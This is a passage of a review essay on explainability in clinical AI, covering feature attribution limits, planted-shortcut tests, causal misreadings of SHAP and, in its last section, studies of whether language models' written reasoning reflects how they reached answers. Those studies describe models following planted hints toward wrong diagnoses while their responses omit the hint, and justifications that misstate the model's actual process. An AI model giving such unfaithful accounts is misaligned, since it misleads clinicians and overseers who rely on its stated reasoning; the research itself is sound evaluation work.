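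*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) replaces the trial deletions with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's features that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take, so it meets Sullivan's elimination rule by construction. With the sepsis alarm at 50%, the only abductive explanation contains both signs, while at 15% there are two, each containing one sign.

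They use this to check whether a model relies on a critical symptom, meaning one that is enough for clinicians to make the diagnosis. For each patient with the symptom, the procedure is:

1. Check the model's output. If it is negative, the model has misclassified the patient.
2. If it is positive, set the symptom aside and ask whether the patient's other features still guarantee a positive output.
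3. If they do, the model can reach the diagnosis without the symptom, and Sonna and Grastien count its reasoning as misaligned with the clinicians'.

This is a strict standard. Suppose low blood pressure is the critical symptom and the alarm sounds at 15%. The model fails the test because high lactate also guarantees the alarm, even though low blood pressure alone would have set it off. We wouldn't normally criticise a physician for having two sufficient reasons. The method as described also needs yes-or-no features, which suits patient records better than scans.

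### Planting a shortcut

Testers who have no known reasons to check an explanation against can build a model whose reasons they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background.

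To confirm that a network had taken the bait, they added the planted feature to images it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class linked with the feature, the network counted as relying on the shortcut. Networks that switched less than 10% of the time served as normal controls. The group then asked three things of each explanation method:

- **Known shortcut:** Does the explanation mark the planted feature when the feature is in the image?
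- **Unknown shortcut:** On images without the feature, do explanations of the faulty network differ from those of a normal one?
- **False alarm:** Does the explanation mark the feature even for a network that ignores it?

When the tester knew what to look for, feature attribution and concept-based methods could detect the tag and the stripes, but they did worse on the blur. No method reliably revealed a shortcut the tester didn't already know about. Attribution methods also sometimes marked the tag for networks that did not use it. These false alarms are more damaging than the misses, because they mean a developer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the model depends on it.

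The group also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect the faulty models. With a warning, only the concept-based explanations helped, and only for visible shortcuts. Clinicians might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they would also face shortcuts that nobody had warned them about.

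*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, but uses a different measure and reaches a more hopeful conclusion: some post hoc methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Both findings can be true, because a statistical comparison may detect a difference between two sets of heatmaps that no person would notice in a single heatmap. A hospital also rarely has a copy of its model without the shortcut to compare with.

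### Changes that should not matter

Stability tests check that an explanation stays the same when something irrelevant is changed. Schuster and Boge's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a constant shift in the input data left a network's predictions identical but made several kinds of saliency map mark the wrong features. It also reports a comparison in which no method was fully stable, although gradient-based methods were more stable than those that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

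A test's result can depend as much on the tester's settings as on the input. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in one layer of the network, and the tester has to choose the layer. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) shows that a concept's direction in one layer may have no equivalent in another, so this choice can change the result. Directions can also become entangled. If most red objects in the training images are triangles, the direction for "red" also partly represents "triangle".

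An unstable explanation is poor evidence about the model, because an equally good run could have given a different one. But a method whose output doesn't depend on the model can easily pass a stability test. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the network's trained weights were randomized, so they were a poor guide to what the network had learned.

### What feature attribution cannot guarantee

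Some failures have mathematical causes that better software won't remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. These methods also treat a feature separately when the model does.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a patient's risk score would rise or fall if one feature changed a little. A test based on the attribution has a sensitivity, the chance that it correctly detects a rise, and a specificity, the chance that it correctly reports a fall. Both refer to the worst case over all the models the user might be facing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

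specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so it reaches this limit. The theorem applies to sufficiently flexible families of models, as neural networks usually are, and to baselines that include cases unlike the patient.

To see why, suppose two models use only blood pressure. Both give a patient a risk of 60%, and both have an average risk of 30% over the reference patients. The scores must add up to the difference, so blood pressure gets 30 points in each model. Yet a slight fall in this patient's blood pressure could raise the risk in one model and lower it in the other, because the score depends only on those two risks and not on how the risk changes near the patient's blood pressure.

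Because a worst-case theorem might not matter much if the bad cases were rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple one-feature models with a randomly chosen coefficient. In the setting they analysed, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to tell which way to change a feature or whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

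Their remedy is to choose a question and test the model directly. Someone who suspects that a watermark affects an X-ray classifier can alter the watermark many times and record the outputs. DeGrave's team did much the same when it swapped markers between COVID-19 X-rays. But the tester has to suspect the watermark first, which was also the problem in the planted-shortcut experiments.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. Take two blood pressure readings that rise and fall together. Training with one random seed may give a model that relies mostly on the first reading, while another seed gives an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. The proof needs only a few steps:

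1. A faithful ranking puts the first reading on top for one model and the second reading on top for the other.
2. A ranking that is stable under retraining gives both models the same order.
3. A ranking that orders every pair of features can't avoid the conflict by declaring a tie.

No ranking can therefore have all three properties. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable under retraining. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models cut ranking reversals to below 1%, but this method reports ties between features that carry the same information.

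Ties are the right answer for a researcher who wants to know which measurements matter. But a hospital that has installed one model needs to know what that model does, and an average over 25 models doesn't describe it. The installed model may rely on the first reading, but that wouldn't show that the first reading matters more in patients.

### When methods disagree

SHAP and LIME rarely agreed with each other in some of the studies that Schuster and Boge cite. When no correct explanation is known, agreement among several methods may seem like a reasonable test. This resembles the biologist Richard Levins's description of truth as "the intersection of independent lies". Scientists likewise trust a result more when several experiments with different weaknesses produce it.

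Schuster and Boge turn this idea into two criteria. They call both of them forms of robustness, but the criteria concern explanations and not the model's performance. The first applies to each method by itself. Let *z* be a case, meaning an input with its output, and let *X*(*z*) be the explanation that the method gives. The distance between cases is *d*′ and the distance between explanations is *d*. For two cases *z*₁ and *z*₂, the criterion requires that

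if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) < *ε*, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) < *δ*

if *d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > *ε*′, then *d*(*X*(*z*₁), *X*(*z*₂)) > *δ*′

Similar cases must get similar explanations, and clearly different cases must get different ones. The context determines how close two cases or two explanations must be to count as similar, and how far apart they must be to count as different. Since two different patients can sometimes warrant the same explanation, the second condition may allow a small share of exceptions. Both conditions also apply when comparing models instead of cases.

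Only methods that meet this criterion go on to the second, which compares methods with each other. If *X̂* is another method with the same goal, and *φ* converts its output into a comparable form, then

*d*(*X*(*z*), *φ*(*X̂*(*z*))) < *ε*

The two methods must also differ when they explain clearly different cases. Otherwise two edge detectors would pass.

In published tests, saliency maps that changed when the data shifted failed the first criterion, and maps that stayed the same after scrambling failed the second. Schuster and Boge overstate the scrambling results when they interpret them as a failure of most saliency maps, because plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

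Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are correct when their errors are independent. Suppose a method marks the tumour in 80% of cases where the classifier used it and in 40% of cases where it did not. If we start with even odds, a mark on the tumour raises the probability that the classifier used it to 67%. If a second method with the same error rates also marks the tumour, the probability rises to 80%, provided the two methods' errors are independent. If the second method always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 67%.

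Explanation methods with different names are often very similar. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network under simple conditions, two well-known methods called DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation give the same result as multiplying the input by its gradient. Under those conditions the three methods always agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. KernelSHAP and LIME also share a weakness, because a model that behaves oddly on unrealistic inputs can mislead both.

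Disagreement between explanation methods is also ambiguous. A gradient and a Shapley value can differ for the same patient and both be correct, because they measure different things. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same goal, but "explain this decision" is too vague to count as one. LIME gave two different pairs of scores for the same sepsis patient when only the width of the neighbourhood changed. Once the question is precise enough for two answers to conflict, a developer can often answer it by testing the model directly, without relying on agreement between methods.

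Schuster and Boge present their criteria as necessary for trust and concede that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. Even as a necessary condition, agreement has the odd effect of failing a faithful method when it is compared with a bad one. They leave it to future studies to measure how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct. Models with planted shortcuts would suit such studies because the correct explanation is already known.

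### Two explanations of one alert

Clinicians seem less troubled by disagreement between explanations than philosophers are. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger a hospital's early-warning score. Each alert came with the three main factors behind it, as identified by two explanation methods.

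For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of the other method's three factors matched it. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The alerts were correct in both cases.

The clinicians were not very concerned about the differences as long as the alert was accurate. Most said that an alert would prompt them to review the patient, whatever reasons came with it. Six indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, but that a factor out of context could make them less certain. Two others raised similar worries about ambiguous factors.

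This attitude is reasonable for someone who is about to examine the patient anyway, but it does little to show which explanation was faithful, because the clinicians judged the explanations against their own view of the patient. A neonatal doctor preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth", which is a test of plausibility.

Rahman and colleagues chose only correct alerts, so the study can't show how clinicians would react if two explanations of a false alarm conflicted. A plausible explanation could then do harm by making the alarm more believable. The group also notes that using a desktop prototype is very different from working on a busy ward.

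### Five levels, from the model to the clinician

Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness need separate tests, and Le and colleagues arrange these tests as a ladder for prototype models:

1. **From branch to prediction:** If the model also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change when someone switches the prototypes off?
2. **From region to prototype:** Does the similarity to the prototype fall when someone removes the highlighted region?
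3. **From prototype to prediction:** Does the prediction change when someone removes the prototype?
4. **From prototype to clinical concept:** Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. **From explanation to clinician:** Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

An explanation can pass one level and fail the next. A prototype of a tumour's spiky edge may match the right region but have almost no weight in the prediction, so it passes level 2 and fails level 3. A prototype of a ward marker could pass levels 2 and 3 but fail level 4. A prototype that passes the first four levels may still not help a radiologist who has already seen the tumour.

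Four studies in the review tested faithfulness, one at level 2 and three at level 3. None tested both levels, so none followed the chain from the highlighted region through the prototype to the diagnosis. Only one study compared clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations.

Nicolson, who led that study, argues that measuring how well a method explains a model may be impossible, and that researchers should instead measure how useful it is to a specified user. For a clinician at the bedside, this means going straight to level 5. The lower levels are harder to skip when the user is an engineer looking for faults, because an explanation helps the engineer only if the faults it points to are really in the model.

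## What a clinician may infer from an explanation

Even when an explanation is faithful, a clinician has to decide what to believe about the patient. Suppose the sepsis alert whose top factor is low blood pressure comes from the invented score used earlier, which puts this patient's risk at 60% and attributes 30 points to blood pressure. The clinician could read "low blood pressure: 30 points" as a claim about the model, about patients in general or about this patient's illness.

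### What the model used

The safest claim is the one about the model. If the explanation is faithful, the low reading raised this patient's score relative to that of a patient with neither sign.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists misreadings found in published papers, including the idea that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. A clinician would make a similar mistake by assuming that the 30 points attributed to this patient's blood pressure are how far the sepsis score would fall if the pressure returned to normal. The score would fall by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, because all 20 points that the two signs share would disappear.

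*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees the SHAP value for a patient's age. The doctor may assume that similar patients get similar values, or that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. Either assumption can be wrong. A plot of many patients' SHAP values can look stable and still misrepresent how the prediction changes when only age changes. The plot and the actual effect match exactly in additive models, where each feature contributes separately, but the sepsis score isn't additive. A developer can see the effect directly by rerunning the model with one value changed.

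### What goes with sepsis

To conclude that a feature is associated with sepsis, the clinician needs the further premise that the feature predicts sepsis by itself in patients like this one. Low blood pressure does, but a model may use another feature only to interpret the blood pressure, as with the suppressor variables described earlier.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) analyses a case where the target and an unrelated variable both affect the same measurement. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them with sepsis, and sedates half of those with sepsis and half of those without. Every patient who is septic or sedated has low blood pressure, and nobody else does. Among patients with low blood pressure, all of the unsedated ones have sepsis, but only 10% of the sedated ones do. An accurate model therefore gives a much lower estimate of sepsis risk when a patient with low blood pressure is sedated,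 and sedation gets a negative score. A clinician could conclude that sedation protects against sepsis, although sedated and unsedated patients get it equally often.

Some features with negative scores really do lower the risk. *cc-Shapley* argues that nobody can tell the two cases apart without causal knowledge.

### What causes what

A clinician who concludes that sepsis has lowered this patient's blood pressure needs two more premises, that sepsis can do this and that nothing else explains the reading. Physiology supports the first, but the alert can't support the second, because bleeding, dehydration and some medicines also lower blood pressure. The model gives two patients with the same readings the same score and explanation, whatever caused the readings.

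More data would not necessarily help establish causation. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, points out that with only two variables, tests of statistical independence can't show which one causes the other. Researchers can extract causal diagrams from predictive models, but Buijsman regards these as a starting point because they often fail to account for variables that affect, or are affected by, both the supposed cause and the outcome.

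Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, tested what explanations reveal when the causes are known. They simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease and trained a model on 20,000 of them. It performed well on new patients, with an AUC of 0.80 and accurate risk estimates. Yet its SHAP values would have misled anyone looking for causes:

- **Smoking** caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but had the least effect on the predictions, because the model already had the patients' blood pressure status.
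- **Older age** raised the risk in the simulation but lowered it in the model. The data covered only hospital patients, and older people are in hospital for many other reasons.
- **Insulin** had no effect on the disease but was the strongest predictor. Diabetes led to both, and the model had no record of diabetes.

Someone who acted on the last result might stop a patient's insulin, which would harm the patient without protecting the kidneys. The group designed the simulation to produce these effects, so it shows that they can occur in an accurate model, but not how often they occur in real models.

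Carriero and colleagues use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between describing (summarising patterns in data), predicting (making accurate estimates for new cases) and explaining (finding out what causes what). They argue that developers build clinical models to predict, and that explainable AI then describes the patterns those models have learned. But a patient who asks how to reduce a high risk wants a causal explanation.

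This limit also applies to interpretable models. Reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect is a mistake that epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy". The assumptions needed for a causal reading usually hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment under study.

### Raising the blood pressure

Raising this patient's blood pressure would lower the score but not treat the infection. It might change the patient's chance of dying, but only studies of treatment, not the alert, can estimate by how much.

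One trial described in the 2025 update of the German *S3 guideline on sepsis* compared two targets for mean arterial pressure in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. After 28 days, 36.6% of patients with a target of 80–85 mm Hg had died, compared with 34.0% of those with a target of 65–70. The difference was not statistically significant, but the higher target caused more heart rhythm problems. The OPTPRESS trial compared the same targets in patients aged 65 and over at 29 Japanese hospitals. It also found that the higher target did not reduce deaths, according to *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*.

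Summaries of the evidence on blood pressure targets differ somewhat. *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (Long and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that 28-day mortality was 3.4 percentage points higher with higher targets, with no difference at 90 days. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled three trials and estimated 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with higher targets, with an uncertainty range from 43 fewer to 24 more.

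These trials show that a higher blood pressure doesn't reliably mean a lower risk of death, even though low pressure is a warning sign. They are not evidence for leaving a dangerously low pressure untreated, and both guidelines favour an initial target of 65 mm Hg.

Some explanations are worded like trial results. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten physicians reviewed patient cases with several kinds of explanation, including statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". This counterfactual explanation means only that the model would predict a lower risk if the cholesterol value in its input were lower. A physician could easily take it to mean that lowering the patient's cholesterol with a drug would reduce the risk by that much.

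Other developers are more careful. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* warns that its SHAP values do not establish that any feature causes sepsis. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, similarly warns that SHAP values do not establish what affects the chance of a live birth, but it also recommends SHAP for communicating with patients. Patients are likely to ask what they can change, and SHAP values do not show whether changing a feature would help.

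### Where the model looked and what it saw

A heatmap requires the reader to infer even more, because of the interpretability gap described earlier. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, discuss a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to recognise tumours in tissue images. Its heatmaps marked coherent regions that medical knowledge suggested were cancerous cells, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels. The heatmap would look the same either way, so a pathologist who sees cancer in it is relying on their own training.

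The blood pressure alert has a smaller gap because it names a measurement. Even so, a model that receives a series of readings might respond to how low the pressure is or how fast it has fallen. If the software records a missing reading as zero, the model might be responding to the missing reading. A clinician who sees only "blood pressure" will probably assume the pressure was low.

### Turning an explanation into a hypothesis

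Boge and Mosig argue that the output of an explanation method can help explain the world only if someone turns it into a testable hypothesis. They compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" of evolutionary biology. With enough effort, a biologist can invent a use for almost any trait, so a plausible story is weak evidence that the trait evolved for that use.

In their earlier paper on biomedicine, they describe a procedure that Schuhmacher and colleagues developed:

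1. A network classifies an image of a tissue sample and produces a heatmap.
2. Researchers use medical knowledge to form a hypothesis about the tissue, such as that the marked regions contain tumour.
3. The hypothesis predicts the result of a second experiment on the same sample. For example, researchers can stain the tissue for known cancer genes, or cut out the marked regions and look for cancer mutations.
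4. If the prediction fails, it casts doubt on the heatmap and the network.

A useful experiment must also separate the hypothesis from its rivals. Boge and Mosig adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a result *E*, here without its term for background evidence:

power = [*P*(*H* | *E*) − *P*(*H* | not *E*)] / [*P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*)]

Explanatory power runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the hypothesis is irrelevant to the result. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that the network responds to tumour or to brightness. They choose samples where most bright areas are healthy. The marked regions should test positive 95% of the time if the network responds to tumour, and 10% of the time if it responds to brightness. A positive test then raises the probability of the tumour hypothesis from 50% to 90%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%. The tumour hypothesis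 has an explanatory power of 0.89 for a positive result.

If the bright areas and the tumours were always in the same places, both hypotheses would predict the same results, so the results could not distinguish between them. A positive test would show that the marked region contained tumour, but not that the network had responded to the tumour.

Boge and Mosig concede that the tumour experiment mainly helps us understand the network. They discuss another network that identifies colon tumours with a DNA repair defect. One of its heatmaps marked mucus-rich tissue, but researchers already knew that such tissue was linked to the defect, so almost all of the explanation came from existing knowledge.

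Boge and Mosig's best example comes from drug research. Feldmann and colleagues used Shapley values to study why models predicted that some molecules would act on two targets in the body. For several molecules, the values highlighted a caffeine structure, which suggested that caffeine was responsible for the double action. A literature search then found a 2008 study, published 13 years before Feldmann's, in which a separate group of caffeine-based molecules did act on two targets. A new experiment that could have failed would be stronger evidence, and Boge and Mosig suggest comparing varied molecules with and without caffeine.

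They found that pathology studies rarely ran such tests, even when they could. Counterfactual explanations are harder to test, since nobody can alter a patient to match an altered scan. But a clinician can check a hypothesis about the sepsis alert with ordinary clinical tests. If sepsis has lowered the blood pressure, there should be signs of infection, and if bleeding has lowered it, the blood count may fall. The alert suggests what to look for, and the test results justify a diagnosis.

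### How well the model is connected to the disease

The amount of testing needed depends on existing medical knowledge. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, defines link uncertainty as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. She compares three equally opaque neural networks.

The first network detects melanoma from photographs. Its link uncertainty is low because extensive evidence connects a mole's appearance with cancer. Deep Patient, which predicts many diseases from medical records, has more link uncertainty. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that routine screening had made the frequency of tests uninformative. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks physicians' decisions to order tests. The third network predicts sexual orientation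 from dating photographs, and its developers used it to support a theory about hormones before birth. The link here is very weak because the network also responded to grooming and photographic conventions.

Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is missing evidence rather than opacity. Low blood pressure has a well-established link to sepsis, so a clinician has much more reason to draw conclusions about the patient's body from an alert that names it than from one that names the time since the last blood test.

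Boge and Mosig object that strong evidence is not enough. AlphaFold2 predicts protein shapes and is closely linked to a large body of experimental data, but its predictions do not explain why proteins fold as they do. Sullivan's account fits the sepsis alert better when the clinician only wants to know whether to suspect sepsis than when a researcher wants to know how sepsis develops.

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the immediate aim of explainable AI from its ultimate aim. The immediate aim is to explain some aspect of a model to someone, whether people call it a black box because they can't follow its workings or because they don't understand its outcomes. The ultimate aim in science is to understand the phenomenon being studied. In medical practice, it is to use the most reliable methods with patients' consent, or to save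 lives.

Boge cites a conference poll in which all but one attendee preferred a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death to an unexplained robot with a 2% risk. An explanation that persuaded people to accept the robot could save lives without teaching anyone about the disease.

*Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) focuses instead on what the user understands. It defines causability as how far an explanation brings a human expert to a stated level of causal understanding, and whether it does so effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction in a particular setting. The term is modelled on "usability", and the paper treats causability as a property of the person and explainability as a property of the system.

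Measuring causability requires a causal model, which most machine-learning systems lack, or a way to translate the system's output into one. Without a correct causal account for comparison, a clinician who was satisfied with a false explanation of a sepsis alert could seem to understand the alert.

### Using explanations to spot odd reasoning

In response to these worries, CHAI argues that clinicians are used to subtle distinctions and can judge for themselves how useful an explanation is once they know that it describes the model. They can still use it to examine a strange classification, such as that of the brain scan where ReX marked the eyeball, and to decide how far to trust the system.

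This is a reasonable defence of showing explanations to clinicians, although CHAI offers no evidence that training prevents the mistake. Odd reasoning is also harder to spot by eye than it seems. In Carriero's simulation, the model's finding that older patients had a lower risk looked wrong but was accurate for hospital patients, and could improve predictions in similar hospitals. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was also accurate for its data, but dangerous as a guide to admission. To tell a harmless pattern from a dangerous one, a clinician needs to know how the data arose and what decision the model will support, so an odd explanation is a reason to ask the developers about both.

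For the sepsis alert, the possible conclusions sort as follows:

| Conclusion | Status | What it needs, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The low reading raised this patient's score compared with a patient who has neither sign | Licensed | Only a faithful explanation |
| The score would be lower if the blood pressure were normal | Licensed with added evidence | Another run of the model with only that value changed |
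| Sepsis is more common in patients with low blood pressure | Licensed with added evidence | Data from similar patients |
| Sepsis has lowered this patient's blood pressure | Licensed with added evidence | Known physiology, and tests for infection and other causes |
| Raising the blood pressure will lower the patient's risk by 30 points | Not licensed | The 30 points do not measure the effect of a treatment |
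| The model is sound because its top factor makes clinical sense | Not licensed | A model can use a real sign of disease and a shortcut together |
| The model is faulty because one of its factors points in a surprising direction | Not licensed | The pattern may be accurate for the patients in the data |

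## Written reasoning from language models as an explanation

A heatmap or a list of Shapley values leaves the clinician to work out why the marked region or feature points to a disease. A language model can also explain this link. For a patient with sudden breathlessness, it might write that a blood clot in the lung is likely because the patient had surgery last week and has one swollen calf and a fast pulse. This reads like a colleague's reasoning, and many developers treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 had methods or safety claims that would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

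### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from the question and everything it has written so far. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is part of the input used to calculate the answer and can change it. But the question alone may already make one answer more likely than the others, and the steps may then simply lead up to that answer.

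A justification written after a decision cannot have produced that decision. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 patients' complaints and the diagnoses doctors had already made, and asked it to explain why the complaints fitted the diagnoses. GPT-3.5 had no information about the doctors' actual reasons. Three other doctors still accepted more of the diagnoses when they saw its explanations. Out of about 475 cases, one doctor accepted 426 with explanations and 399 without, another accepted 397 with and 378 without, and the third accepted 455 with and 414 without. All three saw the explained versions first, so the order may have affected the results. Among the diagnoses that all three accepted, at least one doctor found errors in 30% of the explanations, and at least two found errors in 5%. Some explanations cited symptoms the patient had never reported.

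Newer reasoning models write a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a clinician usually sees only the response, sometimes with a summary of the trace.

### Why the text and the calculation differ

Barez and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the fact that a model makes many calculations in parallel, while a written argument presents a single sequence. In one experiment they describe, researchers examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined memorised patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size with more exact calculation. When it was asked how it had found the answer, its written explanation described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

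A language model can justify a diagnosis with reasoning it didn't use to reach it. Models learn from textbooks and case reports, which are full of well-ordered clinical arguments, so they can write one however they reached the diagnosis.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- **Causal relevance:** The steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
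- **Causal dependence:** The answer comes from the steps and not from something else.
- **Completeness:** The chain includes every critical cause of the answer.
- **Soundness:** The steps meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness is an odd requirement, because an account of a model's reasoning could be faithful even if the reasoning is bad. The group concedes that soundness is not strictly necessary.

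### Planting a hint in a medical question

The usual test of completeness resembles the planted-shortcut tests used on image models. Researchers add a hint that favours a wrong answer, then check whether the model follows it and whether its explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini Pro 2.5 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did.

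In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of hint on 8,627 medical questions. One gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They then checked whether the model's response mentioned the hint on 1,153 of the questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option: evidence | Chose the wrong option: assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
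|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. The hint appeared much more often in the reasoning traces than in the responses, with 81% to 98% of traces mentioning it in the two models whose traces the researchers could read. A clinician who reads only the response can therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning trace.

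Misleading statements also get into real records, for example when staff copy an old diagnostic error from one progress note to the next. Their influence is much easier to detect with the model's reasoning trace than from its response alone. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model look for answers swayed by something other than the clinical evidence. When given a description of the warning signs, it caught 78% of these answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces and wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. From responses alone, it caught at most 32%. They wrote the description using the same data, so it may work less well on new cases.

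Written steps that leave out a hint are not necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their experiments, which were not medical, a hint the model never mentioned could still affect the answer through the written steps.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found much the same in medicine. They took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had followed a hint without mentioning it, cut each trace at several points, and attached the first part to the same question without the hint. The model then completed each partial trace 30 times. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the hint was fabricated evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The written steps therefore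 passed the hint's influence on to the answer, but they omitted the hint itself, which was what a clinician most needed to know.

### Editing the evidence and the reasoning

Another set of tests changes the information cited in a model's reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models for up to five reasoning steps, each quoting words from the question. They then blacked out the quoted words in the question, one quotation at a time, and asked it again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

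This is weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. Exam questions often include several findings that point to the same disease, so a good physician would keep the diagnosis if one of them were removed. The group adds that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

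Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran three tests on medical exam questions, using 14 models in all. In the first, they changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age, the severity of the illness or whether a symptom was present. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, in 72.9% of cases the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", one model kept reasoning about the acute form.

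Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The test did expose reasoning that continued as if the patient had not changed.

In the second test, the group cut the reasoning short, deleted a step or replaced a key word, then had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. In the third, nine models answered without writing any reasoning, and their median accuracy was 0.4 points higher than when they wrote it.

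Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer. In their terms, unfaithful reasoning also misdescribes what did drive the answer. They accept that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check an answer.

Most of these models were small, and even the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the best models of late 2026. The questions were also multiple-choice. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models depend more on their written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them, as a case with weeks of test results might be. The opposite result, in which an edit changes the answer, can also mislead. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), on medical models that read images, points out that a model may change its answer simply because it follows whatever text it receives.

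### Chain of thought and 101 radiologists

None of these tests shows whether written reasoning helps a doctor. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

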